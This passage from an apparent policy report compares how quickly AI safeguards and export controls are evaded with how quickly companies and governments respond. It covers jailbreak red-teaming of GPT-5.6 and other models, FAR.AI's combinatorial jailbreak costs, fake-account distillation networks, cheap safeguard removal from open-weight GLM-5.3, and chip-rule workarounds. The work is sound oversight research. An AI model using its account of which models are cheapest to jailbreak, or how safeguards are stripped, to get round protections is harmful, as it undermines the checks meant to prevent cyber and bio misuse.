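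Biology is among the most heavily defended areas. In cybersecurity, the institute took six hours to develop its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives the same time for getting hacking tips from the then-newest ChatGPT. In every round of GPT-5.6 testing that OpenAI had reported by launch, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix those jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

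These times can be set against the patch cycle. Suppose one attacker works round the clock, takes time *E* to find a jailbreak, and starts looking for another as soon as the company closes the last one after time *W*. The attacker then has a working jailbreak for a fraction of the time equal to

*W* / (*W* + *E*).

If *E* is 7 hours, this comes to 77% when the company responds in a day and 96% when it takes a week. If *E* rises to 70 hours and the company still responds in a day, the figure falls to 26%. Companies can therefore gain as much by making jailbreaks harder to find as by patching them faster, and the institute's 40-fold increase in effort is a bigger improvement than most patching teams could realistically make.

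The UK testers had help that criminals would lack. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let them read its safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policies, and showed them in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Their times are best read as estimates of how quickly a skilled insider could get past the safeguards.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measured cost instead. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the ideas rather than copying the prompts, because they expected companies to have patched widely circulated wordings. The blocks can combine in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

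Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three rounds. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If an attack succeeded on at least half the requests in an area, they tried it on 24 new ones from that area. If it succeeded on at least half of those, they tested it on the area's full set of 72. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least three-quarters of the full set.

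FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports two rounds of tests. In the week of June 29, 2026, the team tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and three models that their makers were about to replace. In the week of July 13, it tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The report gives an estimated minimum cost for the two models that withstood the tests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
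|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 for cyber requests alone cost $24. The costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate.

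The UK institute broke GPT-5.6 Sol and FAR.AI did not, but FAR.AI tested only fixed attacks. It left out methods that repeatedly query a model and adapt to its responses, which take more resources but work better against strong safeguards. The UK testers also had inside information. Together, the results suggest that GPT-5.6 resisted low-effort recombinations of known tricks but not a determined expert. A zero for Claude Fable 5 calls for similar caution, especially because the US government had restricted that model in June 2026 over a reported bypass, before lifting the restrictions (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #76*).

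The results for Grok show that a repair can be uneven. The expert-chosen attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Users can also switch to another company's model. Someone whom Claude refuses may get the same help from Grok, so a fast patch by one company does little to prevent harm if another company's model is capable enough.

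Davies, the head of the UK institute's red team, attributes such differences to investment. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he argues that a model's capability has little to do with its robustness, since it accounted for only about 10% of the variation. Timm and colleagues likewise trace the strongest safeguards in their test to more than a year of work on layered defences. A company can patch one jailbreak in days, but making the next one hard to find may take far longer.

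There is some evidence that a company with weak safeguards can catch up. In August 2026 the security company F5 (2026) ranked Grok 4.5 last in its security index. A later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third. F5 sells security products and its index doesn't repeat FAR.AI's test, so the higher ranking doesn't establish that the same holes have been closed.

### Banned users who return

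A company can also ban the user instead of patching the jailbreak. People searching for a jailbreak often send many suspicious requests. Towards the end of its 2025 work with OpenAI, the UK institute triggered many warnings while developing each universal attack. OpenAI had switched off account bans for these testers, but an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing an attack.

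How much banning an account helps depends on how easily the user can open another. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this separately. In the main test, the developer tells red-team members when it would have banned them and adds time to their score, but lets them continue. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and obtain a new account. The total evasion time is the time spent finding a jailbreak plus the number of bans multiplied by the time needed to replace an account.

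If a search for a jailbreak takes 7 hours and leads to 10 bans, replacing each account in 15 minutes brings the total to 9.5 hours. If each replacement takes two days, the total exceeds 20 days. Replacement time can therefore determine whether the same number of bans is a minor delay or the main obstacle.

Large-scale evaders can replace banned accounts very quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, accused three Chinese AI companies of using fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities by distillation, which means training their own models on its answers. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, including over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek.

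Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so it has an interest in the accusation. It bases its attributions on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Just Security reports that OpenAI similarly told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways round its access restrictions. Fortune (2026) raises the question of where misconduct ends and standard industry practice begins. Companies routinely distil their own models, which Anthropic calls legitimate. It objects to fraudulent access and to competitors' use of its models' answers.

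According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from commercial resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

The earlier formula also describes these networks. Let *W* be the time an account survives before a ban and *E* the time needed to replace it. If accounts last 10 days and replacements take one, 91% of the network is working at any moment. Banning accounts twice as fast reduces this only to 83%. If accounts still lasted 10 days but replacements also took 10, it would fall to 50%. If the reseller keeps spare accounts ready, *E* is close to zero and bans barely interrupt the traffic.

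Replacing a banned account can also be cheap relative to what the account provides. Anthropic's totals average roughly 670 exchanges per account. At an illustrative $5 per account, replacement would add less than a cent to each exchange. In Kane's terms, the ban raises *A*, the cost of evasion, too little to change anyone's decision. Stricter identity checks could raise *A* further, and Anthropic has strengthened them for the educational, research and start-up accounts that resellers most often exploited.

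The copying was also hard to spot by looking at a single account. A request for expert data analysis looks ordinary unless tens of thousands of similar requests arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic has built tools to detect such coordination and shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This shows how fast an evader can change targets while its accounts still work, but not how fast it can replace banned accounts. If a company needs a week to adapt its detection to a new model, the copying would start before the company was ready.

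OpenAI can place a suspicious account under tighter restrictions instead of banning it, and it trained Astra to refuse a wider range of risky requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A user whose account still works for most purposes has less reason to open another. Businesses that serve many people through one OpenAI account can also attach an identifier to each person's requests, so OpenAI can restrict one user without cutting off everyone else, though a reseller that exists to hide its customers is unlikely to supply accurate identifiers.

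### The timing sheets

The two best-documented cases are the UK institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and the banned accounts that Anthropic describes, but the timing information for both is incomplete.

| Stage | Universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | Fake accounts used to copy Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Often within hours, with inside access | No date |
| First use | Within the same hours, in testing | No date |
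| Spread | Not applicable to a private test | Over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts |
| Noticing | When the testers reported them | During the campaign for MiniMax; no date for the others |
| Diagnosing | Before launch; no separate date | No date |
| Deciding | Before launch; no separate date | No date |
| Bringing into force | Fixes for the reported jailbreaks by launch in July 2026 | No date for the first bans; stronger account checks by February 23, 2026 |
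| Enforcing | Institute expected similar jailbreaks to work | New accounts replaced banned ones |

Neither column gives a speed gap in days. For GPT-5.6, evasion took hours, but OpenAI doesn't date the fix for each jailbreak. OpenAI also seems to have noticed these jailbreaks sooner than it would a criminal's, because the testers reported what they found. For Claude, the missing information includes when each campaign began and how long a typical account lasted. Anthropic could estimate both from its logs. The time between a ban and the replacement account's first request would be especially useful.

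Copying a model requires a great many of its answers, so even a late response can help. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but by the time of Anthropic's report, MiniMax had already collected more than 13 million exchanges.

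## Released model weights and what can still be done after a copy is made

Anthropic could ban the accounts that were copying Claude because it controlled access to the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see their requests, repair the safeguards or cut anyone off. The developer can publish a safer version, but anyone can keep using the old one, so the gap between evasion and response never closes for copies that people already hold. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" when the model has dangerous capabilities.

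After a model's weights have been copied, hosting sites and governments can still make an altered copy harder to find or run, so that fewer people use it. Potential victims can strengthen their defences, so that each use does less harm. The developer has more options, but only before release.

### How soon altered copies appear

The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities, on August 28, 2026 (KIberblick, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, adds that after the Anthropic researchers removed the safeguards, the model complied with every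 harmful request in a separate set of tests. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing them at about $1,200.

The evasion time was therefore 32 days at most. Outsiders may have been quicker, since by early October Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had taken down a fork that its creator advertised for offensive hacking.

Few other releases have dates this firm, but the pace of production suggests that an uncensored version of a popular model appears within days or weeks. The security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, describes one account that covered 72 model families in 79 days.

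10a Labs searched Hugging Face for model forks whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. It found 3,471 published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies compressed to run on ordinary computers. People published about 89 new forks a month until a tool released in late 2025 automated the work, and the rate then rose to about 338 a month. These forks can stay in circulation indefinitely (*W* in Little's law has no upper limit), so their number keeps growing as long as new ones arrive.

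The totals depend heavily on how researchers search. 10a Labs used a language model to classify what it found and did not check a sample by hand. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and counted 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 on the same site. These averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. A few very popular models raise that average, since 92% had 10,000 downloads or fewer, and one person or automated system may download the same model many times. For open models as a whole, *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts more than 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading models between November 2023 and March 2026.

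Most of these forks are much weaker than GLM-5.3. About 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' collection have between 3 and 8 billion parameters (individual weights), which is small enough to run on a good laptop. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion, and KIberblick puts the minimum hardware requirement at 217 GB. Someone who wants to misuse the strongest open models must buy or rent powerful hardware, or find a service that already has it.

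### Removal by hosting sites

Taking down one fork does little if other accounts have already copied it. Suppose *n* copies exist and a site finds and removes each with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − *q*^*n*.

10a Labs found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies for each fork, which makes about three copies counting the fork itself. If Hugging Face catches 90% of copies, it misses at least one of the three 27% of the time. The 192 forks from one prolific account had about 1,800 repackaged copies, which makes about ten copies per fork and raises the chance to 65%. Neither figure includes copies on other sites or on private computers, which Hugging Face cannot remove.

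Sites can do more to slow the use of altered models. Three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies, and most people who build applications rely on these ready-to-run versions. New applications built on altered models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the jump in the number of forks, when Ollama, another model library, was making altered models easy to install. 10a Labs concludes that ease of installation matters more than the supply of forks. If so, a library that stops listing altered models could deter many casual users, though not determined ones.

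Hugging Face has acted only occasionally. Its policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code, but a model can lack safeguards without being designed for either. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed the safeguards. After it took down the GLM-5.3 fork in October, the same creator still had another altered version of the model on the site, and the company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. In the earlier study, Lin and colleagues found that the site had flagged 16.5% of altered models as violating its policy. The flag warned users but left the model available. Much of the delay in these cases therefore comes from deciding what the policy forbids, and better detection would not help much when a model's name already shows that it has been altered.

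### Licences and services that run forks

A licence can forbid harmful uses or the removal of safeguards, but to enforce it the developer must identify someone who broke it and take them to court. This is practical against a company with customers and an address but nearly useless against an anonymous account, and the risk of a breach-of-contract claim will not deter a criminal who plans to attack a hospital. Many developers also attach few conditions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, classifies the weights of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as unrestricted. Sources disagree about GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes its licence as the permissive MIT licence, while KIberblick reports that it is not MIT. Export controls provide no further check because the United States has removed its export classification for model weights.

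Services that run forks for paying customers are easier to find. Venice.ai, for example, commissioned an altered version of a model by the French company Mistral and sells access to it alongside mainstream models. A government could approach such a company's payment processors and cloud suppliers, and closing a service would cut off customers who lack the hardware to run a large model themselves. But closing it would not recall the weights, and other accounts had already made 73 repackaged copies of the model that Venice.ai commissioned.

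A government would also need a legal ground for acting. 10a Labs classified 25% of the 1,643 applications it found as explicitly malicious. The other 75%, including chatbots and tools for processing documents, could serve legitimate purposes too. Security researchers have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse questions about attacks. Action against services therefore works best when it targets what they do for customers, such as writing malware to order, rather than their use of a fork.

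### The EU's one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, including anyone who modifies an existing model heavily enough. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a modifier normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP.

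Removing safeguards takes far less compute than that. If the whole $1,200 for GLM-5.3 paid for chips rented at an illustrative $2 an hour, each performing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, the work would use about 9×10^20 FLOP. The threshold in the example is more than 10,000 times higher. The law firm Freshfields explains that a modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute should use one-third of 10^25 FLOP for models that pose systemic risk, and one-third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Even the lowest of these thresholds is nearly 40 times what the removal would use.

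The gap arises because compute is a proxy for what Freshfields describes as the underlying question, whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is a reasonable proxy for new capabilities, which usually take a lot of training, but a poor one for changes to safeguards, because someone can remove them with little compute and greatly increase the risk.

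The European Commission set a high threshold so that ordinary businesses could adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. A threshold low enough to cover the removal of safeguards would also cover a clinic that trains a model on its own records. A separate rule for modifications that remove safeguards would avoid this, but it would still be hard to enforce. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts producing altered models, and 61% of them had published only one. Even above the threshold, the Commission generally limits a modifier's duties to documenting the change, which would not make the modified model safer.

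### What developers can do before release

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer needs to test both the planned release and a version without safeguards, trained further on the dangerous subject and given useful tools, because people will soon be running modified copies. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that they still performed worse than o3, a closed model that it had already judged to be below its high-risk level. Such a test supports release only if the testers try at least as hard as later users will. The testers have to finish before the launch, but users will have years afterward to improve their methods.

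Staged release gives selected people access first. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave security partners access in controlled environments and said it would strengthen the model's safeguards in the meantime. A month later, Anthropic's researchers bypassed what were presumably those strengthened safeguards. Two weeks was also short for the defenders, because software developers take a median of 34 days to create a patch after someone reports a flaw. Most flaws that the partners found on the first day would still have been open when everyone got the weights.

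Another approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, after filtering out text about biology that could help someone build a weapon. They then simulated an attack by training the filtered models further on text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times the resistance achieved by the best methods applied after the main training. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

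Refusal training teaches a model not to share knowledge it still has, so an attacker only has to undo that training. If the knowledge has been filtered out, the attacker has to supply it, which takes expertise, documents and compute. In Kane's terms, filtering raises *A* much more than refusal training does. But O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool, so filtering gives less protection against someone who already has the right papers and wants help understanding them. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and a larger one might work out some of what the filter removed.

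Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's safeguards harder to remove. The developer simulates attempts to undo them during training and adjusts the model so that those attempts fail. According to O'Brien and colleagues, however, existing methods applied after the main training had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile training. Someone who has the weights can also keep trying attacks the developer didn't think of, for as long as they like, without triggering a warning or losing an account. A published score for tamper resistance is therefore best treated as an upper limit, since later attacks will probably lower it.

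Neither method works as well for hacking as for biology. A model needs to understand software flaws to write secure code, so filtering out material about them would damage a skill customers pay for. Z.ai could have left out some of the training, though. Axios reports that the company had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, and according to KIberblick, the model's abilities then grew faster than Z.ai had expected.

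### The months before open models catch up

Even if nobody can recall a dangerous open model after its release, society may be able to prepare before one arrives. Closed models usually reach a given level of ability months before open models do, and defenders can use the closed models in the meantime to find and repair weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute calls this interval "preparation time".

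In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks without human help, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3's weights became public between four and five months after the announcement. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a working attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In another, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Both differences could be due to chance.

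Broader measurements give a range of lags.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
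| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The institute's newer figure combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks covering particular skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. It did worse in simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. In one such attack, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. The institute considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. CAISI, the US testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it was released, but still well behind the strongest closed US models.

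The best current estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by about four to seven months, with the latest measurement at the upper end. It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. The UK institute found a shorter lag in 2026 than in 2025, while Epoch's estimate for general ability lengthened slightly. Epoch's October figure puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview were close in Anthropic's tests. Differences in the skills tested may explain part of this gap. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but trailed both at exploiting them.

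Benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores. It also predicts that Chinese developers of open models will run short of money, perhaps as soon as late 2026, and that this will affect their models three to nine months later. That would lengthen the lag. Successful distillation of closed models would shorten it, and all three companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude publish open weights. A closed developer that replaces slow account bans with effective ones may therefore give everyone else more time to prepare defences.

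Whether a lag of four to seven months is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Developers take a median of 34 days to create a patch, and organisations take a median of 43 days to finish installing it, or about 77 days in total. A four-month lag would therefore leave roughly 43 days to find the flaw and report it. This is only a rough guide, because medians do not strictly add up, and those slower than the median matter most because attackers can choose whom to attack. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, makes the same point by saying that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

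Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when AI agents hacked it in 2026. The UK institute paid about half as much to run GLM-5.2 through a simulated network as it did for comparable closed models, which matters to organisations with small security budgets. A defender that runs the model privately does not have to send details of its own weaknesses to another company, and no developer can withdraw the model during an attack.

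So far, there is little public sign of the harm critics fear. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks the case for banning open models is weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. This is some evidence against an immediate wave of attacks. But the developer has no logs when a criminal runs the model on their own computer, and investigators who find an intrusion may be unable to tell which model helped. Zero-day attacks can also go unnoticed for months, so the lack of attributed attacks in the first month is weak evidence about how many will occur in the first year.

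Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, published an argument that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should give up on restriction and concentrate on securing their own and private systems. That security work is necessary in any case, because a released model stays available. But restricting access to Mythos Preview gave defenders several months to find those 10,000 vulnerabilities, and they would have had less time if Anthropic had published the weights in April.

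## Chip rules: redesigned products, foreign subsidiaries and rented computing

A government cannot recall published weights, but it can limit who gets the chips needed to train the next model. Nvidia designs most of those chips, a few factories make them, and many must cross a border to reach buyers. The United States has used this leverage against China since October 2022. Chinese companies have kept obtaining American computing power, often without smuggling. They bought chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall outside the rules, bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries, and rented chips in other countries' data centres. The redesigned chips were clearly legal, but lawyers and officials still disagree about whether some of the subsidiary purchases and rentals were.

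### Redesigned chips

The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that reached both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on the connections between chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. The A800 matched the A100's arithmetic speed but had connections of only 400 gigabytes a second.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on October 7, 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The part covering chips took effect on October 21, and by November 7 Nvidia had confirmed that it was offering the A800, so the evasion time was at most 17 days. Nvidia had longer to prepare, because the government had already told it in a letter of August 26 to stop sending the A100 to China without a licence. In March 2023 Nvidia slowed the connections of its newer H100 in the same way and sold the result as the H800. The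 H800 doesn't need a separate evasion time, because the same workaround had been available for four months.

BIS announced a revised rule on October 17, 2023. It dropped the connection-speed test and relied on arithmetic speed, both in total and relative to chip size. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) gives the effective date as November 17, but Nvidia told investors that the government had applied the new limits to its chips immediately, on October 23. By then the A800 had been on offer for 350 days, which puts the speed gap at 333 days, or about eleven months. The earlier figure of ten months was based on the announcement dates.

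An annual review could produce a delay of this length by itself. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg mention press reports that BIS would update the controls at least once a year. If a rule-maker revises a rule on the same date each year and a company finds a workaround 17 days after a revision, the workaround stays open for another 348 days, even if the fix takes no time to draft. A workaround found at a random point in the year would stay open for six months on average. The match with the A800 doesn't prove that the annual schedule caused the delay, since BIS also had to find limits that would catch the A800 and spare most consumer chips.

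The repair stopped sales, but buyers kept the chips they already had. In December 2024, fourteen months after H800 sales ended, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Unlike a jailbreak, which stops being useful once a patch works, a chip bought on the last lawful day can run for years. Exposure therefore depends on how many chips buyers collect before the repair and how long the hardware lasts.

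Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, around the October 2023 rule. That rule measured computing power as total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H20 scores 2,368, just under one of the rule's limits, 2,400. The rule set no limit on memory speed, which matters a great deal when running a finished model for users. The H20's memory moves 4 terabytes a second, more than the H100's.

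Details of the H20 reached the press in November 2023. In December, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chip companies that she would control such a redesign the next day. Distributors in China were taking orders for the H20 by about February 1, 2024, some 100 days after the new limits began to apply to Nvidia. The government restricted the chip about fourteen months later, on April 9, 2025, under a different president, in a letter that took effect immediately. It could have sent such a letter at any time, so drafting and publication explain very little of the delay.

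The restriction lasted about three months, until the government allowed sales again in July 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*, US officials all but admitted that they permitted the H20 because it was a weakened product and because they wanted to hold back Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption that applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China would be refused with case-by-case review. The H200 scores about 15,800 TPP, almost seven times as much as the H20. The months since July 2025 therefore can't be counted as response time for the H20, because the government had stopped trying to keep it out of China.

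### Foreign subsidiaries and the AI Diffusion Rule

Export licences often depend on where the goods are going, so a Chinese company with a subsidiary in Malaysia could have chips delivered there instead. BIS addressed this in its October 2023 rule. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo (a group called D:5 that includes China), or to those companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

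BIS then created doubt about whether its own headquarters requirement still applied. On January 15, 2025, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for licensing (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026) and moved the headquarters requirement to a different part of the regulations. When the Trump administration announced on May 13 that it would not enforce the rule, exporters could not tell whether the announcement covered the moved requirement. BIS received questions about this (Holland & Knight, 2026). On May 31, 2026, 383 days after the announcement, it published guidance confirming that the 2023 requirement still applied.

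During that time, some Chinese AI companies reportedly bought Nvidia's newest chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Tolomia's *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (2026) cites Reuters for an estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) gives the same figure but cites the South China Morning Post. Each account relies on one unnamed source, probably the same person. Reuters describes its source as knowledgeable about the chip supply chain.

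Other figures are only a loose check on the estimate. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is 750,000 to 1 million chips. This total can't confirm an estimate of chips bought for use outside China, but it shows that restricted chips have moved in such quantities. Tom's Hardware suggests that the purchases could explain a 366% rise in Malaysia's AI chip shipments, but American cloud companies were also building data centres there, which would have increased shipments too.

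Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already sent it a letter about the licence requirement. If so, large direct sales to Chinese subsidiaries are unlikely. But such a letter binds only the company that receives it, and a server maker or reseller further down the supply chain might have read the May 2025 announcement differently. The estimate is plausible as an order of magnitude, but one anonymous source is not enough to support an exposure calculation.

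These purchases may have evaded the rule while complying with its letter, or they may have plainly violated it. A BIS spokesperson said the guidance clarified requirements that had been in place since 2023, which would make every unlicensed sale a violation. A seller could argue that BIS had publicly promised not to enforce the regulation containing the requirement. BIS has not pressed its position very hard. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence could keep using and servicing them until further notice.

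That concession matters more than the length of the delay. If subsidiaries bought 200,000 chips at a steady rate over the year before the guidance, and each chip works for four years, the chips provide 800,000 chip-years of computing, 700,000 of them after the guidance. If BIS had issued the same guidance six months earlier, it would have halved the number of chips and therefore the computing. Requiring the owners to stop using unlicensed chips would have prevented 88% of the computing, even with the guidance a year late, though BIS would have had to find the chips and persuade other governments to help.

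The guidance also left out a related duty. BIS requires foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, to check that a customer isn't a front for a restricted company. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, pointed out that the May 2025 announcement had cast doubt on this duty too. In *Moolenaar* (2026), a letter published by the House Select Committee on China, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, asked BIS to confirm that the duty remained in effect. He wrote that many in the industry already assumed it did, but that a company could cite the doubt in its defense if BIS took action against it. BIS tightened its foundry rules in November 2026, a year and a half after the announcement that created the doubt.

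### The Entity List and the Affiliates Rule

The headquarters requirement applies only to advanced chips and related goods. For companies on the Entity List, BIS restricts a much wider range of goods, but a list of names easily becomes outdated. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* describes a standard under which BIS treated a subsidiary as separate from its listed parent if the two were legally distinct. An exporter could therefore supply the subsidiary until BIS listed it as well. A newly founded firm isn't on the list either. Its owners can register it in days, while BIS has to learn that it exists, collect evidence and get other agencies to agree to a listing.

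BIS adds names to the Entity List in batches. Miller & Chevalier count 82 additions in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October, then none in the first half of 2026. A firm founded in November 2025 could have traded for at least seven months before BIS added any more names.

The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on September 30, 2025, extended the restrictions to any company in which listed parties own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. Their shares are added together, so a firm is covered if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 25%. The Treasury had long used the same test for financial sanctions, so BIS didn't have to invent a new one. The test doesn't cover a new firm whose owners have no formal tie to anyone on the list.

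The rule was in force for six weeks. After President Trump met President Xi in South Korea, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from November 10, 2025 (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). In exchange, China agreed to suspend the rare earth export controls it had announced in October and to license exports of several other minerals, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but that day BIS extended it through January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

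Exporters had practical objections to the rule. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) warns that they would have to trace ownership even for routine software and cloud contracts, that no commercial screening tool could add up ownership shares across the different US lists, and that European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions might forbid companies from collecting the information. Dealing with these problems could reasonably take some months, but they don't explain the extra two months, because BIS extended the suspension without considering the public's comments, which it set aside for later rulemaking.

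### Rented computing

A company that rents chips in a foreign data centre uses them over the internet, so no chip crosses its own country's border. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, cites a January 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud did not fall under the export regulations. BIS repeated that position in 2014. When it restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, companies there could therefore already rent chips abroad, and the evasion time was effectively zero.

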